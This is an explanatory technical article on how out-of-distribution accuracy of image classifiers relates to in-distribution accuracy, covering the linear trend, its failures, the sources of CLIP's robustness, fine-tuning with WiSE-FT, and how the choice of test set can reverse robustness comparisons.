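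Miller and colleagues state the pattern as a conjecture. For shifts such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 or ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, every model trained in the usual way on the ID data, by minimising its average error there, has an OOD accuracy within one percentage point of

Φ(slope × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + offset),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution and its inverse Φ⁻¹ is the probit.

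The rule has to be restricted to models trained in the usual way, because a simple change to a model's answers can move it off the line. Suppose a model on the line has its answers replaced with a random class for a random half of the images. On the invented baseline of the previous section (w = 0.9, b = −0.5), an ordinary model with 85% ID accuracy has 74.3% OOD accuracy. With 1,000 classes, the altered model has about 42.6% ID accuracy and 37.2% OOD accuracy. The baseline predicts only 31.6% OOD accuracy at that ID accuracy, so the altered model has an effective robustness of +5.6 points, although its relative robustness is about −37 points.

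### A Gaussian model of the shift

*Accuracy on the Line* also contains a small mathematical model in which a line must appear. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. An input x is a list of d numbers, normally distributed around the point μ·y with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θᵀx, the weighted sum of the numbers in x.

The quantity y·θᵀx is positive when the prediction is right. It has mean θᵀμ and standard deviation ‖θ‖σ, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ, so

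ID accuracy = Φ(θᵀμ / (‖θ‖σ)).

The probit of the accuracy is the fraction inside the brackets. It is the number of standard deviations between the average score and the point where the prediction flips.

The distribution shift changes the mean and the noise:

μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ.

Here α scales the original signal, γ scales the noise, and β is the size of a movement in a direction Δ, which is chosen at random with length 1. Putting μ′ and σ′ into the accuracy formula gives

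Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) · (θᵀΔ/‖θ‖).

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The second term depends on the angle between the classifier's weights and the random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, so this term is close to zero. Theorem 1 of the paper makes this exact: with probability at least 1 − δ, the distance from the line is at most

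(β/(γσ)) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / d).

The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. The paper's simulation uses d = 100,000, α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and σ ≈ 0.032. For a classifier with 90% ID accuracy, the line predicts 81.5% OOD accuracy, and the true value lies between 77.7% and 84.9% with 95% probability. With only 1,000 dimensions, the bound on the probit scale would be ten times as wide and would barely constrain OOD accuracy. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests also follow the line in the simulation, though the theorem covers only linear classifiers.

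The linear relationship depends on the classifier's weights being independent of Δ. Training on ID data alone guarantees this, because the ID data contains no information about the direction of the shift. An adversary who knows the weights can break this independence and do damage with a small shift. If Δ is a vector of length 0.03 pointing directly against θ, the classifier in the example falls from 81.5% to about 66% OOD accuracy.

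Pretraining data can break the assumption in a way that puts a model above the line. If some extra training examples come from a third distribution whose mean has also moved along Δ, a classifier that learns from them will tilt its weights towards Δ, which makes the second term positive. In the paper's simulation, adding 50 or 100 such examples raised OOD accuracy and lowered ID accuracy. The classifiers fell roughly on a separate line for each amount, which the theorem does not guarantee.

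Independence does not guarantee a line if the noise is stronger in some directions than in others. If the shift adds equal noise in all directions, a classifier that relies on low-noise directions can have high ID accuracy but lose more accuracy than other classifiers. Two classifiers with the same ID accuracy can therefore have different OOD accuracies, so the points do not all fall on one line. If the shift instead multiplies the noise covariance matrix Σ by a constant, the probit of every classifier's accuracy scales by the same factor, and the points fall on a line.

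Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on real images. When they added Gaussian noise equally strong in all directions to the CIFAR-10 test images, r² was 0.44. When they used noise of similar strength but with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, r² was 0.93. This is the best evidence that the model captures something about real shifts, but the model still gives no way to tell beforehand that fog will produce a line and ordinary noise will not.

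### Models that get the same images right

In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) derive an approximately linear relationship between accuracies on two test sets without assuming any particular form for the data. They start from the observation that image classifiers make similar mistakes. If two models with 70% and 80% accuracy erred independently, the weaker one would be right and the stronger one wrong on 14% of images (0.7 × 0.2). Among 66 ImageNet models, this share was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for about three quarters of pairs.

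In the ideal case, a stronger model gets everything right that a weaker one does. Three such models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% divide the test images into four groups: 60% that all three get right, 10% that only the better two get right, 10% that only the best gets right, and 20% that all three get wrong. A new test set changes the sizes of these groups. If the two groups of 10% grow or shrink by the same factor, the middle model stays exactly on the line between the other two. If the factors differ a little, it stays near the line.

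This argument requires both that the models be similar and that the shift be limited. Mania and Sra give an example in which the accuracies of three perfectly ordered models change from 60%, 70% and 80% to 50%, 90% and 90%, because nothing restricts the sizes of the groups on the new test set. In another example, the shift is no larger than the one Mania and Sra measured between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, but the models make errors independently. Their accuracies become 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, which puts the middle model 16 points off the line. With the same shift and perfectly ordered models, the deviation could be at most 5.5 points.

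That guarantee is loose compared with the actual fit on ImageNet-V2, and real models are only approximately ordered. The result also does not explain why classifiers find the same images hard. It is useful because it shows that, on a mild shift, a model off the line must correctly classify a substantial number of images that more accurate models get wrong.

### Shifts without a reliable line

Camelyon17 is the natural shift where the linear trend fails most clearly. The task is to decide whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains a tumour, and the OOD test images come from a hospital that stains and scans tissue differently from the training hospitals. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50% (chance level) to 95%.

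Averaging each model over ten training runs gave an r² of 0.39, compared with 0.40 for single runs, so chance differences between runs do not explain the weak correlation. Networks pretrained on ImageNet had an even lower r², 0.05. Stopping training when accuracy on held-out ID data peaked raised r² to 0.77, and so did varying the colours of the training images to imitate the differences between hospitals. Combining the colour changes with averaging over ten runs gave an r² of 0.95, though all those models had fairly high ID accuracy.

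The test set's lack of variety probably contributes to the poor fit. Its 85,054 OOD patches come from only ten slides, and patches from the same slide resemble each other. To test this explanation, the researchers built artificial test sets of 10,000 images by altering copies of a smaller number of CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes and cats. The fit was very poor when each class had only one or two original photographs and improved greatly with 100 or more. Limiting the number of original photographs in the training set instead had much less effect.

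The scatter on Camelyon17 also limits what one can conclude from the generative classifier of the previous section. That classifier clearly beat the standard classifier that Li and colleagues used, but some ordinary models do just as well.

A faulty ID test set can also obscure the linear trend. In an early version of iWildCam, photographs from the same burst could appear in both the training set and the ID test set. Fine-tuned networks then had uniformly high ID scores but widely varying OOD scores, so the plotted points formed a nearly vertical band. Splitting the photographs by date gave the much clearer trend in the table.

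How well ID accuracy predicts accuracy under a synthetic shift depends heavily on the kind of corruption. *Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2022) studied CIFAR-10 networks with 50% to 95% of their weights removed. ID accuracy predicted accuracy under altered brightness well, with r² between 0.89 and 0.97 depending on the removal method. Under Gaussian noise, r² was between 0.10 and 0.47, and for one of the three removal methods the slope was negative, so networks with higher ID accuracy tended to do worse on noisy images.

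### When higher ID accuracy comes with lower OOD accuracy

The slope can be negative whenever models can use a spurious feature, a clue that helps them on in-distribution (ID) data but misleads them on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, like gender in the CelebA task. A model that relies on the feature more has higher ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this pattern on Camelyon17. They took ten networks that differed only in the random seed used for initial training, froze all layers except the last, and retrained that layer for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, more passes raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy. They then trained sets of 24 last layers together, with a penalty that pushed each layer to rely on different features.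 These layers covered a wider range of accuracies and showed the trade-off clearly. In some networks, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell.

A large study by Wenzel and colleagues reported no such trade-off on any dataset. Teney and colleagues argue that the selection of models concealed it. When they kept only the models with ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trends disappeared and the points formed a vertical band, as in the earlier study. Many evaluations also keep only the models with top ID accuracy, which leaves a slice of the plot too thin to show a trade-off.

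The Camelyon17 experiment with retrained layers was a narrow test, since most of each network stayed fixed and the clearest trends appeared only with an unusual training method. But Teney and colleagues also found inverse patterns, to different extents, on four of five further datasets with standard training methods. One of the four was Waterbirds, where Li and colleagues had seen both accuracies rise together. Li and colleagues compared separate training runs, while Teney and colleagues plotted every pass of every run. The slope of a baseline can therefore depend on which models are included.

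Teney and colleagues do not claim to know how common inverse trends are, but they expect them under larger shifts. They count the shift from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 as mild, and there ID accuracy closely predicts OOD accuracy. Their results therefore do not undermine the best-known baseline, but they are a reason to plot the accuracies on a new dataset before assuming a rising line.

Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the slope. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, added label errors to two datasets with spurious features. In one of them, coloured MNIST, a network classifies handwritten digits as below five or not, and the digit's colour partly predicts the label. The network trained until it reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few labels were wrong, but one fell as the other rose when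 many were.

The same happened with over 400 networks trained on satellite images in which the region gave a clue to the label. Sanyal and colleagues corrupted each label with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that memorised all the corrupted labels, accuracy on one test set fell as accuracy on the other rose. Among networks that stopped training early or were too constrained to memorise those labels, the two accuracies rose together, though the trend was weaker than among networks trained on clean labels.

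Sanyal and colleagues argue that no real feature of an image justifies a wrong label, so the network must use irrelevant details to memorise it. These details do little harm on ID images, but a shift can change many of them at once. In the linear setting they analyse, OOD error increases with the number of irrelevant features to which the model gives weight. In their simulations, more training data raised ID accuracy but also added wrong labels to memorise, and OOD accuracy fell. A corruption probability of 0.5 is severe, and the reversal requires both complete memorisation and spurious features, so the result describes a risk more than the normal case.

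### Groups that an average hides

OOD accuracy can rise with ID accuracy across a whole test set while falling on part of it. In a hypothetical example, one model has 80% ID accuracy and a second has 90%. On four fifths of the OOD images, the first model scores 70% and the second 85%. On the remaining fifth, the first scores 60% and the second 40%. Overall OOD accuracy still rises from 68% to 76%, and both models could lie exactly on the baseline.

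*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method that searches standard benchmarks for such groups. According to MIT IMES's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Salaudeen trained thousands of models on ID data and looked for OOD examples that the models with the highest ID accuracy tended to get wrong. The researchers separated out the examples that models misclassified most, so that they would not mistake merely difficult images for evidence of a spurious feature.

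A search through enough examples will find some on which better models do worse, even by chance. The finding is meaningful because the groups are semantically coherent, meaning that their images share recognisable content. How often mixing different kinds of example explains a rising line is less certain. The preprint calls the positive correlation "often an artifact" of such mixing, while the version by Salaudeen and colleagues in the NeurIPS proceedings states only that it "can be" one. Either way, a model with an effective robustness of zero may still do better or worse on some kinds of shifted image than its ID accuracy would suggest.

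### Reading a score when the fit is poor

An effective robustness of +5 points would be very large on ImageNet-V2, where standard models lie within about a point of the line, but it would mean almost nothing on Camelyon17, where models with the same ID accuracy differ by up to 45 points in OOD accuracy. A score is therefore best compared with the scatter of ordinary models at a similar ID accuracy, and a new training method needs several runs with different random seeds.

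r² alone does not determine this scatter, because it also depends on how much the baseline models' accuracies vary. Suppose the typical distance from the line is 0.1 logits, or about 2.5 percentage points near 50% accuracy. If the models' OOD accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 logit, r² is 0.99. If the standard deviation is only 0.15 logits, r² falls to 0.56, although the predictions are equally precise. Including very weak models can therefore produce a high r², which does not guarantee small errors for the best models.

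If the line fits closely but has a negative slope, the baseline predicts that models with lower ID accuracy will have higher OOD accuracy. A method that lowers ID accuracy but greatly raises OOD accuracy could therefore have an effective robustness of zero, because its result falls on the line. Raw OOD accuracy is more informative for a user who cares about the shifted data.

Checking the fit requires labelled OOD images. Several algorithms are designed to estimate OOD accuracy without labels, for example from a model's confidence or from how often two models agree. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of them with 1,444 trained models and 29 OOD datasets. Most worked well on synthetic corruptions, but they generally failed on natural shifts.

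## The robustness gains reported for models trained on web data

In the 2020 comparison by Taori and colleagues, models with extra training data reached at most +2.1 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reported far larger gains for CLIP. It used ImageNet as the only in-distribution test set, as did nearly all the work that followed, although zero-shot CLIP never trains on ImageNet's labelled training set.

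### CLIP and a ResNet with equal ImageNet accuracy

Radford and colleagues compared their best zero-shot CLIP model with ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet that has the same ImageNet accuracy. The baseline function predicts the same OOD accuracy for both, so any difference on a shifted test set is a difference in effective robustness. The table gives CLIP's accuracies next to those that *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) reports for a standard ResNet-101.

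| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | +35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 70.0% | +37.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | +51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.2% | +74.5 |

*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) gives a fitted line for ImageNet-V2, with w = 0.9225 and b = −0.4896, which makes effective robustness easy to compute. At 76.2% ImageNet accuracy, the line predicts 64.2% on ImageNet-V2. ResNet-101 has an effective robustness of +0.1 points, and CLIP has +5.9 points.

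The larger differences are harder to interpret. ImageNet-A consists of images that ResNet-50 misclassified, so the closely related ResNet-101 is bound to do badly on it. EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), the most accurate ImageNet model at the time, reached 84.9% on ImageNet-A, more than CLIP. Radford and colleagues suspect that the large amount of creative content in CLIP's training data helps it on ImageNet-R.

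They report that CLIP models shrank the average gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under distribution shift by up to 75% over seven natural test sets (the five in the table and two made of video frames). On ImageNet-V2 alone, the gap fell by about half, from 11.9 points to 6.1.

Part of CLIP's advantage on the video sets comes from class names. An ImageNet model has no "person" class, so evaluators count its predictions of "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver" as "person". CLIP can use the dataset's own class names. Radford and colleagues found that using them raised average effective robustness by 5 points, mostly through large gains on a few datasets. On ObjectNet, it raised accuracy from the 70.0% in the table to 72.3%.

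"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision," the paper that introduced CLIP, argues that zero-shot models should be robust because a model that never trains on ImageNet cannot learn patterns that hold only there. Such a model can still use misleading patterns that its own training data shares with the test sets. The paper also cautions that comparing CLIP with ResNet-101 does not prove that training on ImageNet causes the robustness gap, since CLIP also differs in its training data and its use of language.

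### Five candidate causes

To separate these differences, Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the distribution of its images, the captions used in training, the text prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss. They too measured effective robustness with ImageNet as the only ID test set.

They ruled out training set size without a new experiment, relying on the earlier finding that models trained on random subsets of a dataset stay on the line. Those subsets came from datasets far smaller than CLIP's 400 million pairs, so this is the least direct of the five tests.

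To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed images that had both a class label and their original web text. They started from the web addresses in a 2011 release of the full ImageNet collection and kept the 642,147 Flickr images that belonged to the usual 1,000 classes. They then removed images that were not in the standard training set, along with profane text, and retrieved each remaining image's title, description and tags from Flickr. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 images. For 94% of them, the class name appears in the text.

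They trained a ResNet-50 version of CLIP on these images and captions, and trained the same image network as an ordinary classifier on the same images with class labels. The CLIP model was less accurate, so a fair comparison has to match its accuracy by using classifiers trained on fewer images.

| Training on ImageNet-Captions | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
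|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels, 30% of the images | 29.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Captions, all images | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| Class labels, 40% of the images | 33.8% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% |

The CLIP model scores between the two classifiers on ImageNet, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R. It does worse than both on sketches and better than both on ObjectNet, so training on captions gives no consistent advantage. Neither kind of training produces a model nearly as robust as OpenAI's.

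Fang and colleagues then tested whether OpenAI's text network had learned something useful from 400 million captions that a new network could not learn from half a million. They repeated the training with OpenAI's trained text network in place of a new one. ImageNet accuracy rose from 31.5% to 35.6%, or to 38.3% when they kept the text network's weights fixed, but effective robustness did not improve.

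In their second main experiment, Fang and colleagues instead removed most of the language from YFCC-15M. CLIP does show effective robustness when trained on this web dataset. They searched each image's title and description for the name of an ImageNet class or a synonym. If they found exactly one class, they used it as the image's label and discarded the text. This produced YFCC-Classification, with about 1.7 million labelled images, 11.4% of the original set.

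That was too few to train a comparable model from scratch, so they started with a network trained on all the YFCC-15M images with SimCLR, which uses no text and trains a network to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same image. They then trained this network as a classifier on the new labels, which came from the captions, without using a language model. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the same images with their captions. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

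Prompts did not explain the gains either. In over a hundred trials with one trained CLIP model, Fang and colleagues varied the sentence templates, the class names and the number of synonyms, and surrounded class names with random words. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Replacing a share of the model's answers with random guesses had the same effect, as in the invented example in the previous section.

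To test the effect of the contrastive loss, Fang and colleagues examined networks trained on ImageNet images with SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, which compare images without using text. These networks showed little or no effective robustness. Masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image, showed somewhat more when trained on the same images, but still much less than CLIP. Fang and colleagues did not determine what caused this smaller gain.

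Fang et al. (2022) conclude that the training distribution almost entirely determines CLIP's robustness. Captions help indirectly, because they let researchers train on varied web images without labelling each one. The experiments support the claim about the training distribution well for the two image collections compared, Flickr uploads and ImageNet. Fang et al. also describe the web images as more diverse, but they changed the whole source of the images at once, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of diversity from that of any other difference between the collections.

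### Differences among web sources

If the images matter most, robustness should differ between web sources. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Quality Not Quantity* by training ResNet-50 CLIP models on six sources, with at most 15 million image-text pairs from each. ImageNet was again the only in-distribution test set.

| Source | Origin of the images | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr | 15 million |
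| LAION | Web pages from the Common Crawl archive | 15 million |
| Conceptual Captions | Unspecified web pages | 12 million |
| RedCaps | 350 hand-picked Reddit forums | 12 million |
| Shutterstock | A stock photography site | 15 million |
| WIT | Wikipedia pages in English | 5 million |

No source was best on every test set. Shutterstock gave the best results on ImageNet-Sketch, and RedCaps gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock did much better than the rest on ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-V2, models trained on all six sources followed the same line. The Wikipedia data, though carefully curated, did not necessarily produce more robust models than sources with little filtering.

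The claim that "web-trained models are more robust" is too general, because the effective robustness a data source provides depends on the test set. A score averaged over several test sets also depends on which ones the evaluator includes. For example, a source with many illustrations would have a higher average if the test suite included many drawings.

Nguyen and colleagues found that mixing two data sources gave models robustness between that of each source alone, and so did not combine the sources' strengths. They trained CLIP on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, and the resulting line lay between those of the two sources. Using all 30 million pairs raised accuracy but left the models on almost the same line. When they varied the proportions within a total of 15 million, the line moved smoothly from one source's position to the other's. They saw the same pattern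 when they trained ordinary classifiers on mixtures of CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10.

They call this a dilution of robustness, because the mixture does worse than the better source on each shift. But it also does better than the worse source, so a mixture may still be sensible for someone who does not know which shift to expect.

Averaging the class scores of two separately trained models had almost the same effect as mixing their training data. An equally weighted average of the YFCC and LAION models fell on the same line as a single model trained on equal parts of both sources. A dataset designer can use this to estimate the line for a larger mixture without training a new model on it.

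### How fine-tuning removes the gain

Zero-shot models are usually less accurate on a task than models trained on its labelled data. Practitioners therefore fine-tune them, which means training them further on labelled examples of the task. They may update every layer or fit only a new last layer.

Radford and colleagues fitted a new last layer for CLIP on ImageNet's training set. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, a gain they equate with roughly three years of progress in the field. ImageNet-V2 accuracy rose by 5.8 points, to 75.9%. But accuracy fell by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R.

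The rise in ImageNet-V2 accuracy is no more than the baseline predicts. The line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted predicts 75.8% accuracy on ImageNet-V2 for a model with 85.4% accuracy on ImageNet, so effective robustness fell from +5.9 points to +0.1 even though OOD accuracy rose. Relative robustness, as Taori and colleagues define it, was positive on this test set and negative on the other four.

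Radford and colleagues also fitted CLIP's last layer with only 1 to 128 labelled images per class. These models still had higher effective robustness than existing ImageNet models, but the advantage shrank gradually as the number of labelled images grew. Zero-shot CLIP was also more robust than a version fitted with a few labelled images per class that had the same ImageNet accuracy.

Andreassen and colleagues tested models after every pass through the data during full fine-tuning. They took networks pre-trained on Google's JFT collection and fine-tuned them on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned ImageNet-trained networks on CIFAR-10, using CIFAR-10 as the only ID test set and CIFAR-10.1 as the shifted one. In both sets of experiments, effective robustness rose at first, then shrank as ID accuracy kept improving. Networks that started from random weights never showed much effective robustness.

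The gain on ImageNet-V2 had vanished by the end of training on ImageNet, while some of the gain on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet remained. This helps explain why models trained on extra data had uneven results in the 2020 comparison, since almost all of them had finished training or fine-tuning on ImageNet before being tested.

Andreassen and colleagues also provide evidence about the role of language. They took a network trained on JFT without captions, matched its classes to ImageNet's by hand, and tested it without fine-tuning. Its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points lower than CLIP's, but its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 was the same. They interpret this as a sign that much of CLIP's gain comes from avoiding fine-tuning on ImageNet. This is compatible with the finding by Fang and colleagues, because varied training data can produce a gain that fine-tuning later removes.

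The amount of training data matters more here than Fang and colleagues allow. When Andreassen and colleagues pretrained networks on random fractions of JFT and then fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, peak effective robustness rose with the size of the fraction, then plateaued. They suggest that the amount of data matters only when the pretraining dataset comes from a different distribution than the fine-tuning dataset, which would explain why subsets of ImageNet had shown no effect.

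Models at their peak also correctly classify some images that standard models get wrong. Of the ImageNet images that every standard model in the comparison got wrong (4.8% of the total), the best JFT-trained network at its peak got 10% right, or 237 images. Zero-shot CLIP got about 8% right. Andreassen and colleagues inspected the 237 images and found no common pattern. Mania and Sra argue that a line appears when models tend to get the same images right. The result fits their argument, since these models depart from both that tendency and the line.

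None of their attempts to keep the gain worked. In one, they mixed images from the pre-training dataset into the fine-tuning data so that the network would not forget them. Without this mixing, a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet fell from 69% to 39% accuracy on ImageNet by the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10. With it, the network kept 63% on ImageNet but had no additional effective robustness.

### Averaging weights with WiSE-FT

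Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found a method that keeps part of the gain. WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning) starts with ordinary fine-tuning and then averages the model's weights before and after it:

θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁.

Here θ₀ is the list of all the zero-shot model's weights, θ₁ is the same list after fine-tuning, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If a weight is 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.6 after, α = 0.5 gives 0.4. The result is one network of the same size as the original, so prediction takes no more computation than before.

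The next table shows results for the largest CLIP model. The middle column is the average over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. The last column comes from applying the fitted line above to the published accuracies, with ImageNet as the only ID test set.

| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifts | ImageNet-V2 | Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
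| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% | 70.5% | +5.8 |
| New last layer only | 85.2% | 72.6% | 75.8% | +0.3 |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% | 76.8% | −0.1 |
| WiSE-FT, all layers, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% | 79.5% | +1.8 |

The averaged model is more accurate than either of the models it combines, both on ImageNet and on each of the five shifts. Its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 is lower than the zero-shot model's, and only part of that drop occurs because differences in percentage points shrink at high accuracy. The drop also appears on the logit scale, where the zero-shot model lies 0.27 above the line and the averaged model 0.11. The averaged model is still clearly the better choice for a user, since it is 9 points more accurate than the zero-shot model on ImageNet-V2.

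Averaging the weights of two networks usually produces an inaccurate network. If the two were trained from different random weights, the average does no better than chance. Wortsman and colleagues suggest that averaging works here because fine-tuning stays within a region where networks on the straight line between the weights before and after fine-tuning remain accurate. They consider the exact reason an open problem.

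When only the last layer is fine-tuned, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' class scores, which makes this case easier to analyse. The zero-shot model has a larger gap between its top two class scores than the fine-tuned model on shifted images, and a smaller one on ImageNet. The average therefore tends to follow whichever model is better suited to the image. ImageNet-V2 is an exception among the shifted datasets, because the average follows the fine-tuned model more often there, as it does on ImageNet.

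WiSE-FT also makes accuracy under shift depend less on training settings that can't be chosen using ImageNet accuracy. In one comparison, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart but accuracies under shift up to 8 points apart. Choosing α could raise a similar problem, because finding the best value for a shift requires labelled images from it. Wortsman and colleagues recommend a default of 0.5, and choosing the best α after the fact raised average accuracy over the five shifts by only half a point, to 77.4%.

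The method does not depend on captions or on a strong zero-shot model. For a network trained on JFT, it raised accuracy under distribution shift by 2.2 points, with almost the same ImageNet accuracy. It also improved on ordinary fine-tuning by 3.5 points on a shift in satellite images and 6.2 points on a shift in wildlife images, though zero-shot CLIP scored below 30% on both.

Later work builds on the same averaging step. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) combines it with a different fine-tuning method for CLIP. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies it to language models, to get both the varied answers of an early training stage and the higher first-try accuracy of a later one.

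How much each form of fine-tuning harms robustness depends on the task. In the table, changing only the last layer preserved more OOD accuracy than changing all layers. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) found the reverse in tests across image domains such as infographics and quick drawings, where accuracy was 61% with a new last layer and 73% with full fine-tuning. Without a baseline, these accuracies do not show which method has higher effective robustness.

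### Synthetic and adversarial tests

All the gains so far were measured on unmodified images. Wang and colleagues tested CLIP on seven natural distribution shifts, three synthetic ones and eleven kinds of attack, and compared it with standard networks of the same architecture. They used ImageNet as the in-distribution test set for the distribution shifts.

On natural shifts, every CLIP model they tested had higher effective robustness than the standard models. They also report that CLIP models had higher raw accuracy than their standard counterparts on every natural shift except ImageNet-V2. Their figures support this for the ResNets but not for the vision transformers, a newer type of network. The smaller CLIP transformer, ViT-B/32, scored below its counterpart on ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and both video sets, as well as on ImageNet-V2.

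On the synthetic shifts and attacks, CLIP's average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than that of the standard models. Much of this gap may reflect CLIP's lower accuracy on ImageNet itself, where its version of ResNet-50 scored 59.9% and the standard version 76.1%. Wang and colleagues describe the models' effective robustness to the synthetic shifts and attacks as comparable. CLIP's advantage therefore disappears outside natural shifts, but its lower accuracy alone does not make it less robust as Taori and colleagues define the term.

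The attacks gave mixed results. When an attacker could see only a model's outputs, the standard ResNet-50 kept about 58% accuracy under one method and CLIP's ResNet-50 kept 31%. When the attacker computed the changes on a different network, a ResNet-152, CLIP's ResNet-101 did better than the standard one under all four methods. One likely reason is that the standard ResNet-101 resembles the ResNet-152 more closely, so the same changes cause errors in both.

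CLIP is vulnerable to misleading text in images. In a test of this kind, called a typographic attack, Wang and colleagues wrote the name of a wrong class in eight places on each ImageNet validation image. The accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 68.7%, while that of CLIP's ResNet-50 fell from 59.9% to 22.6%. CLIP's loss was five times as large, which its lower initial accuracy cannot explain. CLIP learns to connect images with words, and a printed word can affect its prediction more than the object in the picture does.

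Wang and colleagues also suspect that some of CLIP's advantage on natural shifts comes from test images that resemble its training data. A separate problem is that they use ImageNet as the ID test set, which is in-distribution for the standard models but not for CLIP. Nguyen and colleagues had already noted that it is unclear what counts as in-distribution for a model trained on general web data, and Shi and colleagues had shown in 2023 that a test set drawn from the web data can reverse the comparison.

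## Why one test set misleads when training data differ

No single test set is in-distribution for both ImageNet-trained and web-trained models. Shi and colleagues tried one test set matching each group's training data and found that which group looked more robust depended on the test set.

### The reversal

One experiment compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, using ImageNet-V2 as the OOD test set. The ImageNet group includes both standard classifiers and CLIP models, so training method alone does not separate the two groups. Some models were trained on random subsets of 5% to 50% of the data to produce a wide range of accuracies.

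YFCC-15M has no class labels, so Shi and colleagues had to build a test set from it. They labelled images by searching for class names, much as Fang and colleagues had done, but only in the tags. They then held out 50 images from every class with at least 100 labelled images, which gave 22,550 test images in 451 classes. The labelling was automatic, so some labels are presumably wrong.

On the logit scale, each group of models closely follows its own straight line. With ImageNet accuracy on the horizontal axis, the YFCC line is above the ImageNet line except at very low accuracies, which is the familiar result. If YFCC accuracy is on the horizontal axis instead, the ImageNet line is mostly higher, even though the models and their ImageNet-V2 accuracies are the same.

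The same thing happened when Shi and colleagues compared 21 models trained on CIFAR-10 with 89 trained on ImageNet. They used CIFAR-10.2 as the OOD test set and mapped ImageNet's classes onto CIFAR-10's ten. Neither group learned from web captions, so the contradiction is not limited to web data or language.

| Groups compared | OOD test set | ID test set | Group that looks more robust |
|---|---|---|---|
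| ImageNet and YFCC models | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet | YFCC models |
| ImageNet and YFCC models | ImageNet-V2 | YFCC | ImageNet models |
| CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models | CIFAR-10.2 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet models |
| CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models | CIFAR-10.2 | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 models |
| ImageNet and YFCC models | ImageNet-R | ImageNet | YFCC models |
| ImageNet and YFCC models | ImageNet-R | YFCC | Neither |

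In every row but the last, the group that looks more robust is the one that did not train on the ID test set's distribution. Shi and colleagues explain that a model does worse on an ID test set that doesn't match its training data, so the baseline function predicts a lower OOD accuracy for it, and its actual OOD accuracy looks high by comparison.

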